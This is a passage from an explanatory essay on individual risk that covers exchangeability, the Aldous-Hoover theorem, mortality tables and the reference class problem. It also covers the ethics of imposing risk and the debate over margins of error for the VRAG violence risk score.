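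The judge would also rarely know the long-run rates. If Karl has failed two papers out of ten, he may be a typical student who has been lucky. As Gelman explains, a *hierarchical model* deals with this by moving each individual's estimate toward the overall average, and moves it further when individuals seem to differ less. Suppose the judge's knowledge of students in general carries the same weight as ten earlier papers with three fails. Her estimate of Karl's long-run rate is then (2 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 25%, and the log-odds calculation gives 44% for Statistics instead of 37%.

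### The Aldous–Hoover theorem

Dawid notes that one could, in principle, use the whole grid without first choosing a formula like the log-odds one. The method comes from a theorem that David Aldous and Douglas Hoover proved independently around 1980, which extends de Finetti's theorem from a sequence to a grid.

Suppose that the grid could go on forever in both directions, and that the judge's probabilities would stay the same if someone shuffled the students or the papers. According to the theorem, her probabilities must then be the same as if each result came from a rule with four ingredients:

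result for student i on paper j = f(α, β_i, η_j, λ_ij)

The inputs to the function f are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. α is common to the whole grid and might represent how strict the examiners are. Each student has a number β_i, which affects all of that student's results, and each paper has a number η_j, which affects everyone who sits it. λ_ij affects only student i's result on paper j. *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (Orbanz and Roy, 2013) uses a slightly shorter version, in which f is itself random and replaces α.

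If we knew f, α, Karl's number and the number for Statistics, only λ for Karl's Statistics result would be left to chance. The probability that he fails Statistics would be the proportion of λ's possible values that produce a fail. Karl's 20% is the average of such probabilities over all papers, the 50% is the average for Statistics over all students, and the 30% is the average over all students and papers. These three averages therefore don't determine the probability for one student on one paper.

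Each paper has its own number, η_j, because a paper has something in common for everyone who sits it. If each student sat papers written for that student alone, paper 3 on Karl's list would have no special connection with paper 3 on Anna's. The judge could then shuffle each student's list separately, and η_j would not be needed. *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays* (2025) proves a theorem for this simpler case, with only α, β_i and λ_ij.

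Given the full results of an infinite grid, the theorem supplies an expert assignment for everyone who judges both the students and the papers exchangeable. It does not assume that ability and difficulty combine in any particular way. For example, one student might be better at essays and another at calculation, so that neither is better on every paper.

This generality also makes the theorem hard to use, and Dawid calls the method "highly non-trivial to implement". The theorem establishes that a function f exists but doesn't identify it, and f could be almost anything. The judge would have to infer f from a limited set of results, without observing the students' or papers' numbers. Different functions can also fit equally well, because one could replace every student's number β with 1 − β and adjust f to compensate. For a coin, a judge with an even distribution for p can use the rule (h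 + 1) / (N + 2) for the next toss. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, report that comparable results about prediction are lacking for grids, apart from a first one in unpublished work.

Even a perfect analysis of the grid might not recover the 45% failure rate from Karl's resits. He may have learned some probability from years of playing poker, which helps him only in Statistics. With one attempt in each cell, λ combines lasting peculiarities like this with luck on the day, and only repeated attempts could separate them. Once the judge knows the resit rate, nothing she learns about other students or other papers should change her probability that Karl fails an attempt, so the rate looks like a good candidate for his true risk of failing Statistics.

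### When each attempt changes the next

Dawid warns against accepting this suggestion too quickly. Suppose that Karl's confidence depends on his results, so that each fail makes him more likely to fail the next time and each pass makes him less likely to. The judge can believe this and still consider Karl's attempts exchangeable.

Dawid's model is an urn that starts with one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a fail. For each attempt, someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another ball of the same color. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one green, so the second is red with probability 2/3. After two reds, the third is red with probability 3/4. For three attempts with one fail, the probabilities are:

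- pass, pass, fail: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- pass, fail, pass: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- fail, pass, pass: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

The order of passes and fails does not affect a sequence's probability. By symmetry, each sequence with two fails and one pass also has probability 1/12, while three passes in a row and three fails in a row each have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Order is irrelevant for any number of draws, so the draws are exchangeable even though the contents of the urn keep changing.

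The proportion of fails will therefore settle toward some limit. The urn's starting contents don't determine that limit, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and depends heavily on the first few draws. If a thousand people each started with an identical urn, about a hundred would end up with a long-run proportion of green balls above 90%, and about a hundred with one below 10%. Dawid quotes Cane's 1977 remark that an observer might feel the differences between clones grown under the same conditions needed explaining, when they could be due to chance.

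Karl might have had a fixed probability of failing from the beginning, or his results might have determined his long-run rate as he went along. His results alone could never show which was true, because any given sequence of results has the same probability under the urn as under a coin with a fixed but unknown p, provided the judge's distribution for p is uniform.

If they created it, there is little reason to call the eventual rate his risk on the first attempt, because the rate depends on attempts he has not yet made and partly on the result of the first attempt itself. The rate is still an expert assignment. In a smaller case, suppose the judge learns that Karl will fail exactly two of his first three attempts, but not which two. Her probability that he fails the first should then be 2/3, even though the urn held one ball of each color before the first draw. The 2/3 is the right bet given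 what she has learned about the future, but it does not describe the urn at the start.

This model would not fit Karl if he studied harder after every fail and so improved his chances. His attempts could not then form an infinite exchangeable sequence, and the judge would have no general reason to use his long-run rate for his first attempt. The urn may better fit a criminal career, which Dawid mentions as a parallel, since committing one offense may make another more likely.

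A Personalist betting on the first draw doesn't need to decide whether the real probability is the proportion of green balls in the urn or the unknown long-run rate, because both lead her to 1/2. The urn is half green. To use the long-run rate, she has to average over its possible values, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is also 1/2. The two approaches still agree after every draw. If the first two balls are green, for example, the urn is then three-quarters green, and the average of her updated distribution for the long-run rate is also 3/4.

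Anyone can look inside a real urn and count the balls. Karl's case has nothing like that to count, so the judge's 1/2 describes only her own uncertainty, and Dawid thinks it has limited relevance for anyone else.

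## Sam's risk of dying within a year: why neither condition is realistic

Dawid admits that coin tosses are unlike most cases in which people ask about risk, so he considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. Sam and his life insurer both have good reason to want to know this risk. Mortality records are plentiful, but they describe other people, and nobody else has Sam's exact combination of characteristics.

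### Reading a rate from a mortality file

To calculate an individualized risk for Sam, an analyst first has to choose attributes that a mortality file records for everyone. Dawid suggests age, sex, smoking, fruit and alcohol intake, and physical activity.

Suppose Sam is an American man who has just turned 60. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, gives the probability of dying within a year as 1.13% for men aged 60, 0.69% for women aged 60, and 2.29% for men aged 70.

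To show the effect of smoking, the table below covers ten years instead of one. The rows that ignore smoking are calculated from the numbers of survivors at ages 60 and 70 in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). The rows for smokers and former smokers come from Medical Xpress (2023) and are based on older data, so the comparison is approximate.

| Group of 60-year-old Americans | Share who die within ten years |
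|---|---|
| Everyone | 11.9% |
| Men | 14.5% |
| Asian men | 7.3% |
| Hispanic men | 11.2% |
| White men | 14.5% |
| Black men | 21.1% |
| White men who used to smoke | 13.2% |
| White men who smoke | 27.3% |

If Sam is a white man who smokes, his estimated risk starts at 11.9%, rises to 14.5% when the analyst adds his sex, stays there when the analyst adds his race, and nearly doubles when the analyst adds his smoking. An analyst without data on smoking would have stopped at 14.5%, with no sign that anything was missing.

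This often happens with published risks. Woloshin, Landsman and colleagues (2023), in *Updating the know your chances website to include smoking status*, observe that such figures often account for age, sex and race but rarely for smoking. They added smoking to a government website, and the National Cancer Institute's *Your Chances* page there now has pie charts showing the chance that "someone your sex, race, age, and smoking status" will die within ten years. The charts show the rate in a group the reader belongs to, although the page's title refers to the reader's own chances.

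### What the file leaves out

A Frequentist who reads 27.3% as Sam's own risk must believe that 60-year-old white male smokers do not differ in anything that affects their survival. But some smoke five cigarettes a day and others forty, and some have diabetes or high blood pressure. An analyst could add these facts to the file, but other influences on survival would still be unmeasured or undiscovered.

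An attribute in the file can also stand in for one that is missing. In the United States, women's life expectancy exceeded men's by 2.0 years in 1900 and by 7.8 years in 1975. Arias and colleagues attribute the widening to heart disease and lung cancer among men, largely because men took up cigarettes early and in large numbers. An actuary in 1975 who used separate tables for men and women was therefore partly separating smokers from nonsmokers. The men's table overstated the risk of death for men who had never smoked and understated it for men who smoked.

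Even the recorded attributes may be wrong. Arias and colleagues adjust their death rates because death certificates sometimes misstate a person's race or ethnicity.

Each added attribute divides the data into smaller groups. Suppose a file covers a million people and each new attribute is a yes-or-no question that splits every group in half. After ten questions there are 1,024 groups of about 977 people each. After twenty there are 1,048,576 groups, with an average of about one person in each. Thirty-three questions define about 8.6 billion groups, more than the number of people alive. Real attributes split people less evenly, so some groups stay large while others are empty much sooner.

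The rates become unreliable well before that. At a one-year death rate of 1.13%, about 11 of the 977 people would die. By chance, the number could plausibly be as low as 5 or as high as 18, a rate of 0.5% or 1.8%. In a group that contains only Sam, the rate will be 0% if he lives and 100% if he dies, and nobody will know which until the year is over. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, describe the same trade-off for an insurance customer called Alice. If everyone in her reference class must be identical to her in every way, she is its only member.

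A Frequentist would need a class that the philosopher Wesley Salmon called *objectively homogeneous*, meaning that no further division of it would produce a subgroup with a different rate. Roth and Tolbert point out that this requirement covers every possible division, so nobody can verify it with finite data, even for a class that meets it.

Suppose, for example, that an eleventh attribute would split the 977 people who match Sam on ten attributes into halves with true death rates of 0.8% and 1.5%. On average, about 4 people in one half and 7 in the other would die. But even if the attribute made no difference, 11 deaths would divide at least as unevenly as 7 to 4 about 55% of the time, so the analyst would have no reason to suspect that people in one half faced nearly twice the risk.

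Searching through more attributes also produces more false positives. Of a hundred attributes unrelated to survival, about five will appear to matter at the usual 5% significance level. The search also cannot include attributes missing from the file.

### Replacing matches with a model

Analysts do not have to insist on exact matches. Dawid mentions the alternative in a footnote. They can choose a mathematical form for the way risk depends on the attributes, estimate its parameters from everyone in the file, and apply the result to Sam. A common choice is *logistic regression*:

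log-odds(death) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₀x₂₀

Each x is 1 if the person has that attribute and 0 if not. With twenty attributes, the analyst has to estimate 21 numbers instead of 1,048,576 rates. The philosopher Burri (2022) notes in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* that modelling requires less of the data and more of the statistical method than matching does.

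The model makes this saving by assuming that each attribute multiplies the odds of death by the same factor, whatever the person's other attributes are. Suppose active nonsmokers have a one-year death rate of 0.5%, smoking triples the odds, and inactivity doubles them. The model gives inactive smokers six times the odds, which is a rate of 2.9%, even if the file contains no inactive smokers. If smoking is more dangerous for inactive people, the true rate for inactive smokers might be 5%, but a file without any inactive smokers would contain no evidence of this.

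Evidence supports some assumptions of this kind. Woloshin and colleagues found that, after age 40, smokers had about the same ten-year risk of death as people ten years older who had never smoked. An analyst with few records of 60-year-old smokers might therefore use the rate for 70-year-olds who had never smoked. But even a well-supported model estimates only the average risk among people with Sam's recorded attributes. Those people differ in ways that the file leaves out, so the model does not satisfy the Frequentist.

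The same is true of a model that uses whole medical histories. With thousands of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, it could distinguish Sam from other smokers much more finely than a life table. But a medical record omits conditions that no doctor has detected. Long records are also nearly all unique, so the model has to treat people with different histories as similar, which it can do in more than one way.

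Roth and Tolbert argue that training a machine learning model "ultimately amounts to finding such groupings automatically" and does not avoid the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023) suggested that neural networks escape the problem because they can sometimes learn from very large numbers of attributes without *overfitting*, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often make different predictions. If the networks had found the one right way to group people, their predictions should agree.

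### What the judge knows about Sam

Dawid thinks the Personalist's condition usually fails too, because she will know too much about Sam to judge him exchangeable with the people in the file.

Suppose the people who match Sam on the file's attributes have a one-year death rate of 2%. The Personalist is Sam's neighbor, and she has noticed that he has lost a lot of weight without trying to. She believes that 4% of the people in his group have lost weight in this way, but that 20% of those who will die within the year have. Her probability that Sam will die is then

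0.02 × 0.20 / 0.04 = 0.10.

The file has no column for weight loss, so she can't use it to check the 10%. But if she bets at 2%, she is ignoring evidence she considers relevant. She could look for a file that records weight loss and match Sam on that as well, but if she kept doing this for everything she knew about him, she would soon run out of matching people.

Roth and Tolbert describe what can happen when someone ignores such evidence. The historian John Hope Franklin was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was Black, as were most of the club's attendants but few of its members. If she had known nothing else about him, guessing that he worked there might have been statistically reasonable. But all the attendants wore uniforms, as Franklin patiently told her.

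The Personalist must also have no relevant information that sets the other people in the file apart from Sam. The Social Security Administration's table uses death rates from 2023. According to Arias and colleagues, life expectancy at birth for American men rose from 75.8 to 76.5 years between 2023 and 2024. A fall in deaths from unintentional injuries contributed most to the rise for the whole population, and a fall in deaths from COVID-19 also contributed. A Personalist who knows this has a reason to distinguish Sam, who is asking about the coming year, from men who were 60 in 2023. She would have a similar difficulty with a file of volunteers for a health study if she thought volunteers were healthier than average.

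As with the coin, either condition can hold while the other fails. An insurer with only Sam's application form may reasonably judge him exchangeable with other applicants who gave the same answers, although they differ in undisclosed symptoms and much else. Sam can't make that judgment if he has had chest pains he hasn't told anyone about.

Suppose Sam is like the rest of his group in everything that affects survival, but a laboratory has mixed up two blood samples and told his doctor that he has leukemia. The doctor is wrong about Sam, but can't regard him as exchangeable with the others.

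Both conditions are doubtful for Angelina Jolie's 87% risk. If the risk is different for each woman, as she wrote, a Frequentist cannot give every woman with the mutation the group's rate. A Personalist who used that rate would have to ignore everything relevant that Jolie's doctors knew about her besides the mutation, including her family's medical history. The testing company also gave the risk as "up to" 87%, so that figure is the top of a range and not necessarily the rate among women with her mutation.

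### Would the figure settle down?

The choice of attributes would matter less if the rate stopped changing once the analyst had added enough of them. Dawid calls this limiting value *deep risk*, the risk given everything there is to know about Sam. He sees no clear reason for the rate to settle, and little evidence that it does. Evidence would be hard to collect, because the group would shrink to Sam alone before the analyst ran out of attributes. A rate that stayed the same after one addition would be weak evidence that it had settled. Sam's ten-year figure stayed at 14.5% when the analyst added his race, then nearly doubled with the next attribute.

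If a Personalist learns an endless list of facts about Sam, one at a time, and updates her probability after each, the martingale convergence theorem implies that she must be certain in advance that her probability will approach some limit. But the theorem sets no bound on how many facts she will need before her probability gets close to that limit, and the limit depends on which facts are on the list. The theorem is also about her own probabilities, so it does not guarantee that death rates in real groups would settle.

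If the facts are detailed enough, the limit may be 0 or 1. Dawid makes this point with a coin toss. Someone who knew the position and motion of every molecule in the thumb, the coin, the table and the air might predict the result perfectly, though perhaps not if quantum effects matter. Similarly, complete knowledge of Sam's body and surroundings might show whether he will survive the year.

If the present fixes the future, each of Salmon's homogeneous classes has a rate of 0% or 100%, because the facts that fix the outcomes would divide any class with a rate in between. Roth and Tolbert allow that the present may not fix the future, and that a 40% chance of rain might still make sense given every observation anyone could make today.

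Dawid has some sympathy for the reply that deep risk was never meant to depend on facts about molecules. If we added only "appropriate" facts at a more superficial level, the probability of heads might settle at some value between 0 and 1. But he finds this account vague, and he adds that even if it worked for a coin, that would not justify assuming that Sam has a deep risk. Someone would also have to decide which facts about Sam were appropriate, and different choices could lead to different limits.

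### Three proposals for choosing a class

Reichenbach sensibly advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". An analyst with good data on smokers would then use the smokers' rate for Sam instead of the rate for all men. But someone has to decide what counts as reliable, and it isn't obvious whether 11 deaths among 977 people would qualify. The choice of class also depends on how much data people have collected. With more data, the analyst might have to switch to a narrower class with a different rate, although nothing about Sam had changed.

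There may also be more than one narrowest class. Roth and Tolbert quote Bolinger's example of a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only 10 of whom paid to get in. Ten of the attendees were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The probability that he failed to pay is 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians, and neither group contains the other.

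These numbers settle the question. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven paying customers if nobody were in both groups, but there were only ten. So one person must be in both, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the counts would not have been enough to answer the question.

Burri also objects that Reichenbach's rule disregards factors on which nobody has collected reliable statistics, even when we understand the causes of an outcome well enough to know that those factors matter. In Sam's case, it would disregard the weight loss.

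Salmon's requirement improves on Reichenbach's rule because it would leave no conflict between classes. Suppose Sam belongs to two homogeneous classes, one defined by genes and the other by habits. People in both classes form a subgroup of each, so their rate must equal the rate in each. The two classes must therefore have the same rate, and Sam's insurer could use either. Salmon's proposal explains what a Frequentist's individual risk might be, but nobody could tell that they had found a homogeneous class. If the present fixes the future, the rate in such a class would be 0% or 100%.

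Hájek argues instead that conditional probability is the basic notion. On this view, "the probability that Sam will die this year" is incomplete, just as "the distance to Chicago" is without a starting point. The probability given that he is a man of 60 and the probability given that he also smokes are different quantities, so they don't conflict and nobody has to explain which is the real one. Hájek thinks this dissolves the metaphysical version of the reference class problem, but concedes that the epistemic version remains, because Sam still has to choose one of these probabilities when he decides how much life insurance to buy.

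Hájek argues that Personalists face the reference class problem too, even though they can use the probability given everything they know. If they require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, they permit almost any opinion about Sam, including ones "that we would normally call ridiculous", and it is unclear why anyone should rely on such a number. If they also require that probabilities reflect observed frequencies, they need a reference class to specify which frequencies.

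De Finetti's theorem avoids this dilemma for the coin because judging the tosses exchangeable ties a person's bets to the long-run frequency. Sam's neighbor doesn't judge him exchangeable with the people in the file, so the theorem doesn't tie her probability to their death rate. Her 10% also depends on how common she believes his kind of weight loss is, and another neighbor might reasonably believe something else.

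### When the risk falls on other people

Burri's conclusion for ethics concerns activities such as driving a car or walking a dog, which could seriously harm a stranger, usually for a small benefit. Under many moral theories, such activities are permissible only if the risk is small enough, and philosophers often just stipulate its size. James Lenman, for instance, compares a careful driver who imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on the locals with a man whose hobby of setting off explosions in his kitchen imposes a one-in-ten risk on his neighbors.

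Burri asks how a real person would obtain such a number. In her example, you own a Pit Bull called Faustus, and you work out from national statistics that dog walking causes about 1.4 accidents per million hours. But your walks differ from the average. Faustus is a breed people consider dangerous, and you live in a crowded city. On the other hand, he is good-natured, you are very experienced with dogs, and you nearly always keep him on a leash.

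You could search for data on each of these factors, but you would probably find very little. You could also guess their effects. Burri imagines you multiplying the national figure by ten for the breed and by two for the city, then dividing it by five, by two and by two again for the factors in your favor. These adjustments cancel out, so you end up back at the national average. But Burri points out that, for all you know, good evidence might show that the breed multiplies the risk by a thousand.

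According to Burri, the relevant probability is the one that a conscientious person who knows statistics well would assign on the available evidence. She thinks such a person would often refuse to give a number, because more factors seem relevant than the evidence allows anyone to quantify. If so, a principle that depends on your individual risk would often leave open whether you may walk your dog, which she finds implausible. She concludes that moral principles about imposing risks should not refer to quantified individual risks.

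A Personalist would object that anyone forced to bet would come up with a number. Burri anticipates this and quotes the philosopher Hugh Mellor, who observed that forcing a man to choose betting odds presupposes that he has a degree of belief for the odds to measure. The disagreement is about whether the forced number expresses an opinion the person already held. Even if it does, Burri's practical worry remains, because a dog owner who guessed a figure would have no evidence to persuade the neighbors that it was right.

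Sometimes we can answer a moral question from the evidence without knowing the precise risk. Burri supposes that people may impose a risk no higher than the national average. Lisa is an experienced handler who lives in the countryside and always keeps her friendly Labrador on a leash. Everything known about her lowers the risk, so she can be confident that hers is below average. The owner of Faustus can't conclude this, because some relevant factors raise the risk and others lower it.

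Burri instead proposes relying on rules of due care, such as leash laws, that society-wide figures support. People should generally follow these rules but may depart from them when the rule's purpose and their own circumstances justify it. For example, a retired police dog handler who adopts an elderly Labrador might justifiably skip a compulsory beginners' course. An inexperienced owner should hesitate to adopt an aggressive dog that could easily overpower him, even if he would always leash it as the law requires.

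Insurers don't need individual risks either. Burri notes that they can rely on average risks as long as they sell enough policies and their competitors don't draw finer distinctions. Suppose Sam's insurer covers 10,000 60-year-old American men for $100,000 each and charges them all the same price. At the official rate, it should expect about 113 deaths in the next year, whether every man has a risk of 1.13% or some are at much higher risk than others. Payouts would average about $1,134 per customer. But if a competitor offered nonsmokers a lower price, many of them would switch, and the men who stayed with Sam's insurer would have a higher death rate than the table gives.

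## A violence risk score: can one offender have a margin of error?

Sam's insurer can work with average risks because it sells thousands of policies. A parole board decides about one offender at a time, but the risk score it uses also comes from group data. Since 2007, psychologists and statisticians have argued about whether such a score needs a second, much wider margin of error when an expert applies it to one person.

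The argument began with the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. An assessor scores the offender on twelve items, and the total determines his category. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) explains that the developers studied 618 violent offenders with mental disorders at a center in Penetanguishene, Ontario. The developers gave most weight to the characteristics that best separated those who reoffended from those who didn't.

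The table shows how many offenders in each category committed another violent offense over about seven years. In 2007, the psychologists Stephen Hart and David Cooke and the statistician Christine Michie published the intervals in the last two columns.

| Category | Offenders | Reoffended | Rate | 95% interval for the group | "95% interval" for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
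| 2 | 71 | 6 | 8% | 4–17% | 0–82% |
| 3 | 101 | 12 | 12% | 7–20% | 0–84% |
| 4 | 111 | 19 | 17% | 11–25% | 1–86% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 6 | 96 | 42 | 44% | 34–54% | 4–93% |
| 7 | 74 | 41 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| 8 | 29 | 22 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

The rows add up to 618 offenders, of whom 192 reoffended. (A preprint by Imrey and Dawid gives the total as 608 in one passage, but their own table also adds up to 618. Some accounts describe the rates as covering ten years.)

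Hart, Michie and Cooke took the last column to mean that we can be 95% certain that a category 5 offender's probability of reoffending lies between 3% and 91%. The individual intervals for all nine categories overlap, so by this standard the instrument could not distinguish a category 2 offender from a category 8 offender. They concluded that the margins of error for individuals were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

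### Wilson's formula with one person in it

Both columns of intervals come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Suppose the true rate in a group is θ, and researchers draw a random sample of n people. The proportion who reoffend in such samples, θ̂, varies around θ with a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). In about 95% of samples, it falls within z = 1.96 standard deviations of θ. Wilson's interval contains every value of θ that would put the observed proportion within that distance. Its two ends are therefore the solutions of

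(θ̂ − θ)² = z²θ(1 − θ) / n,

which are

θ = [θ̂ + z²/2n ± z√(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For category 5, n is 116 and θ̂ is 41/116, or 0.353. The formula gives (0.370 ± 0.089) / 1.033, so the interval runs from 27% to 44%. If the true rate were 27%, an observed rate of 35% would only just fall within the usual range of sampling variation.

To get an interval for an individual, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept the observed rate of 0.35 but changed n from 116 to 1. The formula then gives (2.271 ± 2.136) / 4.842, or 3% to 91%. They acknowledged that this use of the formula was ad hoc but defended it as an approximation to what better methods would give.

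Imrey and Dawid object that a sample with n = 1 and θ̂ = 0.35 would contain one offender, 35% of whom had reoffended. In their example, an arm or a leg attacks someone while the rest of the man reads the morning paper. The example uses a rate of 13%, which researchers had observed in two real samples of sex offenders.

| Offenders in the sample | Reoffenders | Result of Wilson's formula | Could the sample exist? |
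|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 13,000 | 12.8–13.2% | Yes |
| 167 | 22 | 9–19% | Yes, observed |
| 107 | 14 | 8–21% | Yes, observed |
| 50 | 6.5 | 6–25% | No |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3–44% | No |
| 5 | 0.65 | 2–56% | No |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0–84% | No |

A real sample of one offender has a reoffending rate of either 0 or 1. The formula gives an interval of 0–79% for a rate of 0 and 21–100% for a rate of 1. Even these intervals don't have the stated 95% reliability, because the formula relies on an approximation that fails for very small samples. If the true rate is 20%, the interval misses it whenever the sampled offender reoffends, so it contains the true rate only 80% of the time.

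Imrey and Dawid consider a different error more serious, that of assuming a change in n changes what the formula estimates. Suppose a fire destroyed all but one of the 116 records for category 5. Researchers could still use the formula with n = 1, but the interval would be very wide because they would know very little about the rate in category 5. It would still be an interval for that rate, not for one man's risk.

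Hart, Michie and Cooke tried to make their procedure intuitive with a card game in which a player wins unless he is dealt a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 74–76% for his winning rate. For a single deal, it gives 12–99%, and they took this to mean that he can't be confident of winning or losing. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, agrees that the player shouldn't be confident, but not because of the interval. The player knows that three-quarters of the cards aren't diamonds, so his probability of winning each deal is exactly 75%, however many he plays. That 75% already expresses his uncertainty about the next card. The 12–99% interval would suit only someone who knew nothing about decks of cards and had drawn a card that was one-quarter a diamond, which is impossible.

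### "We must plead guilty to some of the charges"

The first statistical reply came within months, in a letter by Mossman and the statistician Thomas Sellke, *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'* (2007). They wrote that the formulas "just don't mean anything" with 1 in place of n. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean if all anyone knows about a man is his category.

In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) accepted some of the criticisms, including that their method was ad hoc. They blamed the developers of the instruments for not using methods that would allow a direct calculation. But they said their conclusion still held, because anyone who rejected the wide margins of error had to admit that the margins for individuals were unknown or incalculable. They considered that just as unacceptable when lives and liberty were at stake.

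They also argued that the ordinary interval of 27–44% could apply to an individual only if the instrument carved "nature at its joints", sorting people perfectly into categories. This is close to the Frequentist's condition that the people in a category do not differ in any relevant characteristic. Hart and colleagues were right that nobody believes the VRAG sorts people this well, but it doesn't follow that each man has a risk with a margin of error of 3–91%.

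Cooke and Michie tried again in 2010, using psychopathy scores and later convictions for 255 offenders. They borrowed a formula from linear regression, which statisticians use to predict measurements such as a person's weight from their height. People of the same height have different weights, and the data show how much those weights vary. An interval for the next person's weight has to allow for that variation, so it stays wide however large the sample is. Imrey and Dawid explain that the formula does not carry over to reoffending. The data record only whether each offender was convicted again, so they do not show how much risk varies among men with the same score.

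### Why one outcome per person is not enough

A better formula could not have solved this problem. Imrey and Dawid show why with two very large imaginary groups. In the first, every member has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the second, 60% of the members are certain to reoffend and the other 40% are certain not to. Both groups have a reoffending rate of 60%, so we can't work out a member's risk from the group rate alone.

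Suppose researchers draw two members at random from one of the groups and record whether each reoffends. In the first group, the probability that both do is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, that exactly one does is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and that neither does is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The probabilities are the same in the second group, because each draw has a 60% chance of selecting someone who is certain to reoffend. Unlike in the first group, chance here affects only who is drawn, not whether they reoffend.

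The argument works for samples of any size and any mixture of risks. Let R be the individual risk of a member drawn at random. The probability that this member reoffends is the average of R over the group, which is the group rate R_G. If researchers draw n members independently, and one member's behavior doesn't affect another's, the probability of any particular list of outcomes with h reoffenders is

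R_G^h (1 − R_G)^(n−h).

This expression depends on the average risk but not on how the risks vary around it, so no statistical method can use the results to tell apart two groups with the same average.

Recording more attributes can help up to a point. If the young members of a group reoffend at a rate of 80% and the older members at 40%, the group's members can't all have a risk of 60%. But we still can't tell from the 80% rate whether every young member has a risk of 80% or their risks vary around it.

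Researchers could learn about individual risks by observing the same people repeatedly. The table compares the two groups over periods of equal length, assuming that each person's risk stays constant and that what happens in one period doesn't affect the next.

| What researchers observe | Violence both times | Violence once | No violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, one period each, all risks 60% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
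| Two people, one period each, all risks 0 or 100% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| One person, two periods, all risks 60% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| One person, two periods, all risks 0 or 100% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

With five periods for each of ten people, the difference would be obvious. If everyone's outcomes were certain, each person would be violent in all five periods or in none. If everyone had a 60% risk in each period, most people would have mixed records. Each person would have only about a 9% chance of being violent in all five periods or in none, and the chance of this happening for all ten people would be about 3 in 100 billion.

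Two periods per person are enough to estimate the average of R², because a person with risk R is violent in both periods with probability R². That average is 0.36 in the first group and 0.60 in the second. The averages of R and R² together determine the variance of the individual risks. Each further period lets us estimate the average of the next power of R. Kirsch used the same kind of averages to recover a Personalist's distribution μ from her probabilities for runs of heads.

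A neurologist can count the months in which a patient had a migraine and estimate her risk from that record, as long as her condition is stable. Imrey and Dawid mention epileptic seizures and new dental cavities as other examples. Violence can occasionally be studied in the same way. In one project, researchers held weekly interviews about violence with 132 people with mental illness and with others who knew them. But nobody would release an offender repeatedly to measure how often he attacks someone. Even if they did, each attack might make the next more likely, as each fail did for Karl in the urn model.

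Imrey and Dawid conclude that a statistical interval for one offender's individual risk cannot exist without data on his own reoffending. Without such data, we can say only that his risk is between 0 and 100%.

### A bet of 60 cents in either group

A Frequentist with one outcome per person can estimate the 60% rate as precisely as the sample allows. That rate is also each member's individual risk if everyone has the same risk, but it is wrong for every member if the outcomes are certain in advance, since each person's risk is then either 0 or 100%. The data can't distinguish these cases, so treating 60% as one man's own risk requires an assumption that these data can't test.

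A Personalist who knows only that a man belongs to one of these two groups should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he reoffends, whichever group he comes from. In the first group, his risk is 60%. In the second, she gives probability 0.6 to his being one of those certain to reoffend and 0.4 to his being one of those certain not to, so her probability that he reoffends is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

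It would matter if she had to bet on the same man twice. Suppose she considers the two groups equally likely, and he is violent in the first period. Her probability of violence in both periods was ½ × 0.36 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.48, so her probability for the second period is now 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80. It would still be 0.60 if she knew he came from the first group, and 1 if she knew he came from the second.

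Mossman illustrates the Personalist's position with the VRAG's numbers. An aunt leaves her nieces, Mary and Kathy, nine jars of pennies, and they bet on whether pennies drawn from the jars come from the Denver mint. After 618 draws, with each penny returned to its jar, the results match the VRAG table exactly. For example, 41 of the 116 draws from jar 5 have produced Denver pennies.

Mary treats each jar separately and adds half a Denver penny and half a Philadelphia penny to its record. Her fair price for a dollar ticket on a Denver penny is therefore (0 + ½) / (11 + 1), or about 4 cents, for jar 1, and 95 cents for jar 9. She avoids prices of 0 and 100 cents because a short run of identical pennies doesn't prove that a jar contains only one kind. Her price for jar 4 is 17 cents, and Kathy would gladly buy at that price. Kathy has heard that the proportion of Denver pennies changed steadily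 from year to year, so she uses all nine jars to estimate each one, and her 95% interval for jar 4 is 16–24%.

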